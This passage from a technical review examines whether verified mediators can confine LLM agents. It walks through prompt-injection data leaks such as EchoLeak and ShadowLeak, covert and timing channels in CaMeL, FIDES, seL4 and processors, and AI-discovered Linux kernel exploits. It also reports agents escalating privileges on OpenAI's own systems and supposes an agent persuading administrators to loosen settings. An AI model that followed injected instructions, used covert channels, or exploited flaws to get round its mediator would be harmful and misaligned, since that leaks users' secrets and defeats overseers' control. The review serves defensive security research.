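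Where practical, a better solution is to have the message written by a component that has never had access to the secret. That component has nothing to reveal, whatever convention it shares with the recipient. This works for an appointment reminder, but not for a letter explaining a test result.

The risk also depends on who receives the message. An honest customer who gets an oddly worded email learns nothing from it. A support desk that answers anyone who writes to it is more exposed, because the recipient may be the attacker who planted instructions in text the agent reads.

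### EchoLeak

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the best-known leak from a commercial assistant, in which a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without a subtle convention. Copilot answers questions using a person's emails and files, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024.

The email contained instructions disguised as ordinary business text. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. Copilot's answer then included an image whose web address contained confidential data. The recipient's software requested the image automatically, as it does for any image, and the request delivered the data to the attacker. The recipient didn't have to click on anything and would at most have noticed a missing picture.

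Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which finished fixing it on its own servers in May. The researchers made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers that used it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

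*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar, earlier flaw in Copilot, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a link carried the data out. The user had to click the link for that attack to work, so EchoLeak, which made the request automatically, was more dangerous.

In Lampson's terms, the image address resembles the bill, since it is a normal output that serves another purpose. A mediator could also have missed this leak because Copilot only displayed an answer, and other software requested the image. If the formal model had an event for showing an answer but none for the request that followed, it would have omitted the step that sent the data out. With the request in the model, EchoLeak is a fairly easy case for labels, because the address depended on confidential data and a mediator that tracked labels correctly would have refused to send it outside.

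Dongol also models EchoLeak, using a comparison like the one between Anna and Ben. An agent that never obeys the malicious email requests the same image in two runs with different user data. An agent that obeys it requests different images, so the requests leak the user's data. The model shows that a list of approved web domains doesn't prevent this leak.

Relative integrity holds in the same model. An honest email could have contained an image with that address, so the attacker hasn't caused any action that was otherwise impossible. A company that tested only for unauthorised actions would have missed the leak. Dongol's fence stops the leak by withdrawing permission to fetch images, but users then lose the images in honest emails too.

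*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a comparable problem in another product, ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. In an attack called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email could make the feature send data from the user's inbox to an attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer that monitored its own computers might never have seen it. *Silent Egress* (2026) used network traffic to show that agents can send out sensitive information through tool calls when nothing in their written output reveals the leak, so reading an agent's answers wouldn't necessarily help either.

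Even the pattern of an agent's web page visits can reveal information. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied four agents and found six such channels that differed in capacity and reliability.

### Refusals that carry information

In Moon and Varshney's model, a refusal has no effect on the outside world, but the agent learns that the mediator refused and can act on that later.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) examines how an agent can leak what it learns from a refusal. Suppose a planted instruction makes an agent ask for someone's salary record, and the mediator refuses. The agent hasn't received any of the record, but the refusal may show that the record exists and is protected. If the agent then mentions this in an email, an ordinary label tracker won't flag the email, because no secret data reached the agent. One refusal reveals little, but a long series could show an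 attacker which resources exist and how the company protects them. The paper also cites an experiment in which agents inferred from refusals alone that somebody was monitoring them.

His remedy is a monitor called ARM, which keeps a graph of the agent's tool calls and the data they return. ARM adds each refused call to the graph and links it to the next call, since nobody can tell whether the refusal influenced the model. It then refuses any call that such a link reaches.

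The evaluation compares two versions of the monitor on three attacks that Chinaei built by hand. One version has the graph, and the other checks only whether a value appeared earlier in the session. The first attack uses a refusal. The second passes untrusted text through an intermediate tool, and the third exploits a record in which some fields are trustworthy and others aren't. The version with the graph blocked all three, and the simpler version blocked none. Each check took less than a millisecond.

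This shows that the graph contains information that the simpler version lacks. It is weak evidence of how ARM would perform in use, because Chinaei designed each attack to need one of the graph's features, and no language model was involved. He acknowledges that the simpler version is deliberately minimal and doesn't represent the best existing systems.

The rule is crude. It can block a harmless call because it follows a refusal, and Chinaei warns that it can miss a leak several steps later. The published algorithm may be stricter than this warning implies. When ARM blocks the call after a refusal, that block is another refusal, which should make ARM block the following call too. If the algorithm is taken literally, one refusal would end all useful work in the session. Chinaei gives no false alarm rate, so it is unclear how the prototype behaves over a long session.

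It seems better to make refusals uninformative. A refusal reveals a secret only if the decision or its explanation depends on that secret. If the mediator refuses every request for the personnel folder with the same words, whether or not the file exists, the agent learns only the rule, which Sistla and colleagues assume an attacker knows anyway. However, an honest agent then gets less help correcting a mistake. When informative refusals are unavoidable, a system can at least count them, as Trident does with its feedback budget.

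### Side channels in CaMeL

Refusals with identical wording can still leak a secret if the decision to refuse depends on it. Garby and colleagues found two examples of this in CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan as a program before reading untrusted text.

First, when a program branches on a secret, CaMeL updates the labels of variables that change on the branch that runs. It can't update the labels of variables that would have changed on the other branch, because that code never runs. A label can then depend on the secret in a way that the tracker misses, and so can a later decision to allow or refuse a message. Researchers have known since the 1970s that systems which track labels only while a program runs have this weakness.

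Second, CaMeL may try again after a policy blocks an attempt, and the software that does this is outside the part that tracks labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret. Seeing whether one attempt was blocked reveals at most one bit, which most designers would accept, but repeated attempts can reveal much more. Limiting the number of attempts would at least limit the total.

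In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, mention three further signals that CaMeL doesn't block by itself: how often a loop runs, whether an operation fails, and how long it takes. They recommend limiting loops, handling errors uniformly, and making operations always take the same time. These are sensible standard precautions, but the paper reports no tests of them in CaMeL.

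FIDES, another system that labels an agent's data, makes some of these compromises deliberately. As Garby and colleagues explain, it doesn't track secrets through branches. It also has an option, turned off in its evaluation, that lets values from a small set, such as yes or no, pass a policy check. Each such value carries little information, but a reviewer looking at a particular run can't tell a harmless one from a leak.

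Other defences resemble CaMeL and FIDES in this respect. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the main defences that work outside the model and concludes that most control actions well but handle leaks and side channels poorly.

### Theorems that leave out timing and termination

Machine-checked proofs about agents don't remove all these gaps. The noninterference theorem for the language behind Garby and colleagues' Randori compares the probabilities of different results, because a language model's answers are partly random. Programmers can write a retry loop inside the part of the language that tracks labels, which avoids one of CaMeL's problems. But the theorem is "termination-insensitive", meaning it doesn't rule out leaks to someone who can observe whether a run finishes.

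Several other proofs have exclusions of this kind:

| Proof | What it is about | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney's PocketFlow mediator | Each step of every run | Timing and hardware behaviour |
| Jiang and colleagues' PerMIT | Pairs of runs with the same schedule and length | Timing and termination |
| Garby and colleagues' Randori | The probabilities of results when secrets differ | Leaks through whether a run finishes |
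| Dongol's models of agents | An agent and a reference agent that never obeys untrusted text | Timing, side channels, and whether a visible request happens at all |

The last exclusion in Dongol's row matters for agents that contact outsiders only in certain circumstances. If an agent writes to a specialist only when a patient's test is positive, even a blank message reveals the result. Dongol's comparison covers only pairs of runs in which the visible requests happen at the same points, so it excludes this leak.

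An operator can hide the timing of replies by sending them on a fixed schedule, with dummy messages when there is nothing to say. Earlier research summarised in the covert-channel monitor paper found that less demanding measures, such as random delays and adaptive padding, still leak information, and that only a truly constant rate defeats a determined observer. A constant rate is feasible for an agent that sends one report a day, but it would be a nuisance in a conversation because every answer would have to wait as long as the slowest one.

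## Timing channels in the hardware below the proof

Sending replies on a fixed schedule hides their timing from people outside the building, but not from other programs on the same computer. Programs that share a processor also share its caches, the small, fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. One program's activity can therefore make the next one run faster or slower. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover this kind of leak.

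### What seL4's information-flow theorem covers

*seL4: from General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) presents seL4's confidentiality proof, which applies to all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code at that time. The proven property "enforces confidentiality on storage channels and logical time". Storage channels include memory and registers, and logical time is roughly the order of events, counted in steps and timer ticks instead of nanoseconds.

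The theorem is strong within that scope because it assumes that all programs running after start-up are malicious, work together, and know the whole system's code and configuration. The researchers also found real channels while working on the proof. For example, seL4 deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a program that gave up its own reference could learn whether another reference remained. The researchers closed this channel by requiring a spare copy of each such reference to be kept where no program could reach it.

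To see what the theorem leaves out, suppose program A holds a secret bit. It uses little memory if the bit is 0 and a lot if it is 1. Program B runs next on the same processor.

| | Secret is 0 | Secret is 1 | Part of the 2013 model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's memory and registers | The same | The same | Yes |
| B's data still in the cache | Most of it | Little of it | No |
| B's running time | Shorter | Longer | No |

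Noninterference requires that B see the same thing in both cases. B does in the model, because it contains only the first row, but on a real machine B can learn the secret if it has a clock.

Murray and colleagues wrote that timing channels through shared caches certainly existed in seL4, and that on ordinary hardware the most one could expect was to slow them down. Heiser and Klein later wrote in *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) that seL4's verification "has no concept of time".

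The model can also omit places where data is stored. The 2013 paper describes a hypothetical processor with an extra register that the kernel never reads and does not clear between programs. The theorem might still hold for this processor, although the register would be an obvious channel. The register defect that the seL4 developers fixed in July 2026 was quite similar.

### How fast the caches leaked

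Cock, Ge and colleagues (2014), in *The Last Mile*, measured these leaks on seL4, collecting about 2,000 hours of observations over a year. For the cache channel, they assumed the worst case, one program deliberately signalling to another. They used six processors and tried two countermeasures. Cache colouring gives each program its own part of the larger cache. Instruction-based scheduling switches programs after a fixed number of instructions, rather than a fixed time, so that a program can't use the switches as a clock.

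The capacities below are in bits per second.

| Processor | Released | No countermeasure | Instruction-based scheduling | Cache colouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMX.31 | 2005 | 1,400 | 0.1 | 7.1 |
| E6550 | 2007 | 1,500 | 9.5 | 76 |
| DM3730 | 2010 | 1,800 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AM3358 | 2011 | 1,600 | 0.6 | 5.0 |
| iMX.6 | 2011 | 2,100 | no result | 12 |
| Exynos4412 | 2012 | 2,400 | 400 | 27 |

On the Exynos4412, a 256-bit key could leak in about a tenth of a second without a countermeasure. Cache colouring increased this to about ten seconds, which is a big improvement but still offers little protection for the key.

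Both countermeasures worked best on the simpler processors. Instruction-based scheduling was nearly perfect on the oldest one, but on the Exynos4412 the signal to switch programs arrived slightly late, by an amount that depended on what was in the cache. This scheduling also works only if the receiving program has no other clock. That rules it out for most software an agent would run beside, since any program with a network connection can get the time from outside.

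The remaining capacities may also be underestimates. On the AM3358, colouring seemed to leave 5 bits per second, but another way of observing the same system gave 2,900. The researchers also found a previously unreported channel in a counter that Arm processors provide for measuring time. This channel could carry 1,100 bits per second, though an operating system can close it by giving each program its own version of the counter. Even where the data show no channel, there may be one too slow to detect.

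These processors are long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to the capacity of a channel on a current server. The figures are less relevant than the reason newer processors did worse, which is that their extra speed came from undocumented mechanisms that the kernel's developers could neither see nor fully control.

### Spectre, Meltdown and the processor's manual

A processor's manual describes what each instruction does to memory and registers, and serves as a contract between hardware and software. It leaves out caches and timing so that manufacturers can build faster processors without breaking existing programs.

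In 2018, researchers disclosed two groups of attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploited this omission. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) notes that nearly every modern processor from the major manufacturers was vulnerable. Processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, and memory and registers end up as the contract requires. But the discarded work can leave traces in the cache that depend on data the program should never have been able to use.

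A verified mediator can have this problem too. Its proof covers the steps the program takes according to the contract. The processor may also briefly carry out steps the program never takes, such as those that would follow if a failed check had succeeded, and the proof doesn't cover these. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) points out that Spectre can cause leaks from code that isn't malicious, so the mediator's own code could leak information.

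For Spectre at least, it seems more accurate to call the contract too weak than to say manufacturers broke it. Software developers could add workarounds but couldn't prove them sufficient without knowing more about the hardware than the contract specified.

### Time protection

Operating systems have long stopped programs from reading each other's memory. Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2018) argued in *Time Protection* that operating systems should also stop programs from affecting each other's timing. They built an experimental version of seL4 that does this between domains, the groups of programs that the kernel keeps apart.

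The kernel first divides whatever hardware it can. It controls which memory each domain gets, and in the larger caches the location of data in memory determines where its copy can go. By choosing the memory carefully, the kernel can ensure that two domains never compete for the same part of the cache. The number of separate parts, or colours, is

S / (w × P)

where S is the size of the cache, w is the number of places in which it could put a given piece of data, and P is the size of the blocks in which the kernel hands out memory. The Exynos4412 has a 1,024-kilobyte cache, with w = 16 and blocks of 4 kilobytes, which gives 16 colours. The small data cache inside each core of the E6550 has 32 kilobytes and w = 8. That gives a single colour, so there is nothing to divide.

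The kernel has to reset such small caches, and the processor's other records of recent activity, when it switches from one domain to another. Resetting takes longer if the previous domain changed a lot of data, so the length of the switch could itself reveal something about that domain. The kernel therefore waits until the longest possible switch would have finished before starting the next domain.

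The kernel's own code and data can also carry information. When the researchers coloured the programs' memory but let the domains share one kernel, each observation still revealed 0.79 bits. Giving each domain its own copy of the kernel, together with the other measures, reduced this to 0.0006 bits, which their method could not reliably distinguish from zero. The kernel must also hold back interrupts from one domain's devices while another domain runs.

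On an Intel processor, emptying and refilling the small caches took at most 27 microseconds, compared with 520 for all the caches. If the kernel switches domains every 10 milliseconds, this takes about 0.3% of the time instead of 5%. Colouring leaves each domain with only part of the cache and prevents domains from saving memory by sharing one copy of the same code.

The hardware was a bigger obstacle. Buckley and colleagues explain that mainstream Intel-compatible and Arm processors had internal state that no documented instruction could reset. Some of it was in the branch predictor, which guesses which way a program will go, and some in the prefetcher, which loads data the program will probably need. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that in some cases the kernel couldn't switch the feature off either. No improvement to the kernel could have closed those channels.

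Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, went on to change the hardware itself by adding an instruction called `fence.t` to an open-source RISC-V processor. The instruction clears the vulnerable state inside the core and makes the length of a switch independent of what happened before. Buckley and colleagues report that it removed every known timing channel of this kind on that processor, needed 0.4% more silicon, and added no more delay than emptying the data cache alone. However, the processor is fairly simple and executes instructions in order, unlike the processors in most servers.

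### Bringing time into the proof

*Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison, Buckley and colleagues, 2023) puts the missing rows of the table into a formal model. Besides memory, the model includes a clock and two kinds of hidden processor state: state the kernel can divide and state it can reset. The researchers classify each piece of hidden state as one kind or the other and assume the worst about how programs affect it, so they don't need to describe how any particular cache works.

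Write s ∼ᵤ t if domain u sees the same thing in states s and t, and let s′ and t′ be the states one step later. The property is that

s ∼ᵤ t ⟹ s′ ∼ᵤ t′

whenever s and t also agree on the schedule and on whatever the running domain is allowed to send to u. The older theorem has a similar form. The main change is in what u can see, because while u is running this now includes the clock and the hidden state that could affect its speed. In the earlier example, a kernel that let B's running time depend on A's secret would fail.

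The rule about waiting becomes a sum. If a switch should begin at time T₀, the next domain starts at

T₀ + w₀ + w₁ + w₂ + w₃

where w₀ is the longest delay from handling another interrupt, w₁ and w₂ are the longest times for clearing the shared part of the larger cache and the state inside the core, and w₃ is the longest time for the rest of the switch. Nothing that the previous domain does can change this sum. But if somebody has underestimated one of the four numbers, a switch may finish late and reveal something about the previous domain. Engineers have to establish these bounds separately, since the theorem takes them as given.

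The theorem, which has been checked in Isabelle, allows domains to communicate through approved channels. In one example, an untrusted web browser may reach the network only through a trusted filter. The system must prevent hidden communication between the browser and the filter while allowing them to communicate openly. An agent, its mediator and the outside world are arranged in the same way, so this is the kind of theorem needed for a mediator.

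The theorem is about a general model of an operating system, however, not about seL4's code. To connect the two, Buckley and colleagues had to deal with the fact that nobody outside the manufacturer knows the exact order in which a processor accesses memory. They replaced the order with a set, TA, of all the addresses that the kernel might touch while it works for a domain. If D is the part of memory that belongs to the domain, the condition is

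TA ⊆ D

The proof then covers every order of accesses within that set. This also keeps refinement from introducing leaks, because an implementation can't choose an order the proof left out. The result holds only if the kernel satisfies this condition and the hardware meets a list of requirements, and it covers only a single core and domains that never communicate.

Nobody has yet proved that seL4 satisfies the condition. The processor stops ordinary programs from touching memory outside their domain, but no hardware mechanism restricts the kernel in the same way, so only a proof can rule out the kernel doing so. Liang worked on the step from the kernel's Haskell version to its C code. He assumed that the Haskell version stays within the domain's memory, showed for a few small functions that the C code then does too, and argued that the method would work for the rest of the kernel.

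*Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) reports that, as of June 2026, the proof for the kernel's abstract specification was in progress and the refinement down to the C code was still to come. The original plan was to record every address as the kernel touched it, but this left more than 685 breakages in the existing proofs even after some repairs. The team now aims instead to prove once that the kernel's references never point outside the permitted memory. This work is for complete isolation. The team was also building a version that allows one-way communication, which is difficult because reading a shared page can leave a trace in the cache that the sender can detect.

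For the proof to apply to their processors, manufacturers would have to guarantee three features that Sison lists: an instruction that resets all the state inside a core, one that resets chosen parts of the larger caches, and a reliable way to wait until a fixed time. Cheshire, an experimental RISC-V platform, has all three. Software substitutes may work in practice but are much harder to verify. For instance, a kernel can push old data out of a cache by loading new data, but proving that this always works would require knowing exactly how each cache chooses what to replace.

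### Agents on rented servers

Most companies run agents on rented servers, often alongside other customers' programs. For public clouds, Ge and colleagues tried only to prevent accidental leaks, which let one customer spy on another. They considered deliberate leaks impossible to prevent there, because a customer's program can usually send messages to the outside world anyway.

A mediated agent is different because it shouldn't be able to send whatever it likes. If the agent might be hostile, deliberate leaks matter, and for these the researchers assume that only one domain runs at a time, even on a multicore processor. Otherwise two programs can signal each other through their shared connection to memory. Few cloud companies would accept this restriction, because they make money by keeping all the cores busy with different customers' work. A company with valuable secrets would do better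 to rent a whole machine for the agent, which costs more but removes other customers' programs that might receive a signal.

Customers who rent servers also rely on promises about hardware they can't inspect. AMD's protected virtual machines are supposed to keep a customer's data secret even from the company that runs the server, but researchers published attacks on them in November 2026. It would therefore be unwise to treat even a manufacturer's explicit promise as settled.

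An observer can exploit a timing channel from another machine. In another experiment, Cock and colleagues tried to tell which of two encrypted messages a server had processed from how long it took to respond. They were almost always right when measuring from an adjacent machine. When they measured from Oregon, with the server 12,000 kilometres away in Sydney, they could still guess correctly 63% of the time from a single response, compared with 50% by chance. Repeated observations would improve their accuracy.

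The encryption library's developers had released a version that was supposed to take the same time for every message. With that version, the guess made from the next machine was still right 62% of the time. Holding each response until a scheduled moment reduced this to 57% and used less processor time, though the simple prototype began losing messages at about half the usual load.

None of these experiments involved an agent. An agent's response times vary much more than an encryption library's, which adds noise, but some of that variation probably depends on what the agent has read and how many steps it took, so it could leak information. Without measurements, we can't assume that the noise would hide the leak.

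Timing leaks threaten secrecy rather than control over an agent's actions, so a proof that limits those actions normally remains useful despite them. The exception is a mediator whose checks depend on a secret. If it uses a cryptographic key to verify a manager's approval and that key leaks, an attacker can forge approvals, and the mediator will allow actions that nobody approved while still meeting its specification. Keeping the key on a separate machine that runs neither agents nor other customers' programs seems a cheap precaution.

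## Whether the guarantee holds as agents become more capable

A flaw in a compiler, kernel or processor exists whatever agent runs on the machine, but the agent's abilities affect whether it can exploit the flaw. This complicates the attractive claim that a verified mediator's guarantee doesn't weaken as models improve.

Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee holds as agents become more capable, because their theorem covers every sequence of requests an agent could make. They compare a mediator to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when operators lose control, whatever the cause. Safety methods that act on the model itself, they argue, rest on assumptions that get harder to verify as models improve. For example, a model that can tell training from real use may keep a dangerous habit through safety training. The main assumption behind a mediator is that the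 deployed program, which is ordinary software, matches its formal description. They conclude that a more capable agent can't defeat the mediator through the modelled actions, and that the mediator can fail only if the program doesn't match its description or the specification has a gap.

### The theorem and the risk

Let A stand for all four premises of the end-to-end guarantee, and C(g) for the statement that agent g does nothing the mediator was meant to prevent. The guarantee has the form

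for every agent g, A ⟹ C(g)

This differs from a claim one could call constant risk, though the two are easy to confuse. Constant risk means that the chance that a premise is false and the agent exploits it is equally small for every agent.

Let q be the probability that at least one premise is false, and e(g) the probability that g then does something the mediator was meant to prevent. If every premise is true, the theorem leaves no chance of this, so the total risk is

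P(not C(g)) = q × e(g)

The theorem puts no limit on e(g). Suppose there is a 2% chance that the kernel has an exploitable flaw, and nothing else can go wrong. An agent that would never find the flaw poses no risk, while one that would find and exploit it half the time poses a 1% risk. The theorem is true of both agents, so it doesn't imply that the risk is constant.

The risk still can't exceed q, however capable the agent becomes, because e(g) can't be more than 1. If a company knew that q was one in a million, its guarantee would be practically independent of the agent's capability. If q were 50%, the company would be relying mostly on the agent's limitations or good behaviour. A proof removes the verified code from the things that might be wrong, but q still includes everything else.

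### How capability affects each premise

**Every effect passes through the mediator.** Installing a better model doesn't open a new network connection, but a better model is more likely to find one that the engineers overlooked. The company may also give it more tools because it can do more with them, and each new tool may have an undeclared effect, which increases q.

**The policy matches what people meant.** The set of permitted actions stays the same, but a more capable agent can search it more thoroughly for a harmful combination. Newer models can also reduce the risk, since they resist injected instructions better and probably make fewer honest mistakes. How e(g) changes therefore depends on the agent's goals as well as its abilities.

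**The mediator and the machine behave as described.** As long as the proof's assumptions hold, no agent can make the verified code break its specification. But a flaw in the unverified code may be harmless for years because nobody can find it, and then become dangerous when a new model can find it.

**No information escapes by another route.** A limit on a known channel's capacity applies to every possible encoding, so it holds however skilled the agent is, but it gives no protection if the agent finds a channel that nobody has measured.

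A more persuasive agent may also get approvals from a human reviewer that a less persuasive one wouldn't. It might even persuade an administrator to loosen a setting, so that a premise that was true when the company checked it becomes false. In that case q depends on the agent too, and the limit in the previous section no longer holds.

### 948 flaws in the Linux kernel

The best recent evidence concerns the operating system beneath the mediator. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated system that finds software flaws, shows they are exploitable and writes patches. In a single run that cost $1.2 million, it did this for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel. Each flaw lets someone with limited access to a computer gain full administrator rights. Tether and many other mediators rely on this kernel to confine the agent.

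According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), OpenAI's system examined 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated environments, and then produced 1,169 working exploits. OpenAI traced these exploits to 948 distinct flaws. The test machines ran a standard Linux distribution with its protections turned on. In a sample of the exploits, OpenAI found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted.

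OpenAI had carried out a similar run in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct flaws exploited | 166 | 948 |
| Total cost | $513,690 | about $1.21 million |
| Cost per flaw | about $3,090 | about $1,280 |

The October run cost 2.4 times as much and found 5.7 times as many flaws, even though the kernel's developers had spent another three months fixing bugs. The bigger budget must explain some of the increase, and OpenAI may have improved the rest of the system as well as the model. Still, the cost per flaw fell by more than half in three months, which is strong evidence against constant risk. The agents had become much better at finding flaws in a kernel that was, if anything, slightly safer.

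*OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* (Kovacs, August 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used a kernel flaw to gain extra privileges on the company's computers.

For a mediator that relied on the version of Linux in the October run, q is effectively 1, since the premise was false in 948 known ways. The risk is then simply e(g). If a machine has n flaws and the agent finds each one independently with probability p, its chance of finding at least one is

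1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of finding a given flaw | 1 flaw | 10 flaws | 948 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 61% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 65% | nearly 100% |

These probabilities are only illustrative, and real discoveries aren't independent, because an agent that understands one flaw will often recognise similar ones. But the table shows why a large trusted base can seem adequate for a long time and then quickly become inadequate.

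OpenAI instructed its agents to look for flaws and gave them over a million dollars' worth of computing, so its run doesn't show what an ordinary agent would do at work. An agent also needs some way to exploit the flaws it knows about. If its only tool looks up appointments, it could know about all 948 flaws and still be unable to exploit any of them. A narrow interface therefore reduces e(g) as well as making the proof easier. The findings are more worrying for agents that run arbitrary programs on the kernel that is supposed to confine them.

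### Defenders have the same models

Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) reports that the October run also produced proposed patches, and that human researchers reviewed the findings before reporting them to the kernel's maintainers. Anthropic reports that its model Mythos Preview found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and OpenBSD's developers have fixed it. Once defenders fix a flaw, no future agent can use it, however capable.

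TechSpot (2026) reports that each Linux kernel release fixed about 500 security flaws for several years, and that the number has risen to nearly 2,000 as AI systems find more of them. This probably means the kernel is getting safer, although the figure doesn't measure how many flaws remain or how many new ones developers are adding.

Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them. Radar Digital reports that by the end of the ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the 948 flaws, about 6%, had fixes in the kernel. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion. Each report takes up some of the maintainers' limited time. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a programme with the security firm Trail of Bits in which experts review the findings and help write patches. Even after the maintainers accept a fix, the company that runs the agent has to install it.

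Defenders have some advantages. They can examine a system before the agent arrives, using the same model that the agent will use, and they can shut down features they don't need. But they have to deal with every flaw, because the agent needs only one. If defenders fixed 95% of the 948 flaws, 47 would remain, and an agent with a one-in-ten chance of finding each would find at least one 99% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic, because the remaining flaws should be harder to find. However, the July run missed hundreds of flaws that the October run found, so a search with today's model may miss flaws that next year's model would find.

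Using AI to write proofs could help more, because a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. Moon and Varshney identify the labour of writing specifications and proofs as the main obstacle to wider verification, and they used language models to do most of it. If this work comes to take little enough effort, developers could prove many things they now have to assume. The unproved code that the 2026 audit of seL4 examined would be a good candidate for proof.

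Making proofs easier to produce helps with some premises more than others. It can shrink the part of q that comes from software, and perhaps the part that comes from hardware whose designers publish enough detail. Proofs can't show that a policy captures what people want, so somebody still has to test and argue about specifications.

Moon and Varshney acknowledge that whether the deployed software matches the description remains an open question, but say the difficulty of answering it depends on engineering effort rather than on the AI's capability. This seems only partly right. The amount of code to examine doesn't depend on the agent, but engineers have to examine it more thoroughly when the agent is more capable, because it may easily find a flaw that a weaker agent would miss. Their practical advice is more cautious than their general claim. They recommend a sandbox beneath the mediator,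 citing a recently disclosed Linux flaw that had gone unnoticed for nearly a decade.

### The debate over provable safety

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a much broader case for proof in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that it is the only dependable way to control AI systems far more intelligent than people, because even those systems can't do what is mathematically impossible. People wouldn't have to understand such a system, because AI could find the proofs and a simple program could check them. They also wanted chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets the required rules.

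*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, divides the problem into three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides checkable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise of no harm. A mediator like the one for PocketFlow can be seen as a modest version of this approach, with a world model that ends at the boundary event.

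Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the harms people worry about most happen in the physical world, where proofs don't apply directly. A proof is about symbols, and any model of a physical system is an approximation. Even a good model needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and somebody has to keep inspecting the equipment to make sure it still matches the model. This is hardest when biology or human behaviour is involved. For example, whether a new DNA sequence would make people ill depends on processes that nobody can simulate in full.

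Parts of this objection have good replies. Dalrymple and colleagues don't require a complete model, and a model can include its own uncertainty. Engineers can also avoid a difficult prediction by forbidding more than necessary. A laboratory machine could refuse every DNA sequence that isn't on an approved list, so nobody would have to predict what an unfamiliar sequence does to a human body. Mediators use the same approach when they restrict payments to known suppliers. Both restrictions also block harmless cases, such as a safe new sequence or a legitimate new supplier. Someone still has to decide what belongs on the list and make sure that nobody has tampered with the machine.

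Some of this disagreement is about logic and can be settled. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that a valid theorem applies to a superintelligent agent as much as to any other, and Dickson is right that a proof alone can't establish anything about a physical machine. These points are compatible because, as Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain in *BP*, a proof is a deduction about a formal model, whereas a claim that a real system is secure depends on observation.

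Their example is row-hammer, an attack that changes the contents of a memory cell without writing to it. Formal models normally assume that only a write to a cell can change it. The attack doesn't refute a proof based on that assumption, but it can still compromise the verified computer. Similarly, flaws in Linux could not refute Moon and Varshney's theorem, and the theorem provides no evidence about how many flaws Linux has.

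Murray and van Oorschot also distinguish three things that "secure" could mean:

- The system withstands the attacks that people actually make over some period.
- It withstands every possible attack.
- It withstands every attack that is feasible for an attacker with specified powers.

Security proofs normally establish the last of these for a formal model, but people outside the field tend to think they cover every possible attack. Moon and Varshney's theorem is also of this kind, since the agent in it can only choose among the modelled actions.

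The remaining disagreements are about likelihood. They include how accurate a model of a laboratory or a processor can be, how many flaws remain in a trusted base, and whether defenders will find them before a hostile agent does. Dickson's doubts are strongest for guarantees about biology or society. They matter less for a mediator that controls access to files, because engineers designed the computer to behave predictably and can test whether it does. The Linux findings show that even this easier case can fail badly when the trusted base is large. Tegmark and Omohundro's view that proof is the only dependable approach is also partly a prediction about how well other methods will work.

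### What a proof is worth if an assumption may be false

Murray and van Oorschot quote an earlier remark by van Oorschot and Cormac Herley that a formal guarantee "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions". This is useful even when q is hard to estimate, because reviewers can spend their time on the assumptions instead of the verified code, but only if they can find the assumptions. Benjamin Pierce, a computer scientist and leading expert in the field, told Murray and van Oorschot that he had needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to lecture on it.

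Working on a proof can also improve a system in ways that don't depend on the finished theorem. When the seL4 developers stated precisely what their proof didn't cover, they warned about a hypothetical register that the kernel never clears. Within a month, Anna Lyons found a real channel of this kind on a processor for which they had verified the kernel. The proof hadn't ruled out the channel, but the warning had identified a good place to look. The developers then used proofs about a detailed model of the processor to look for others.

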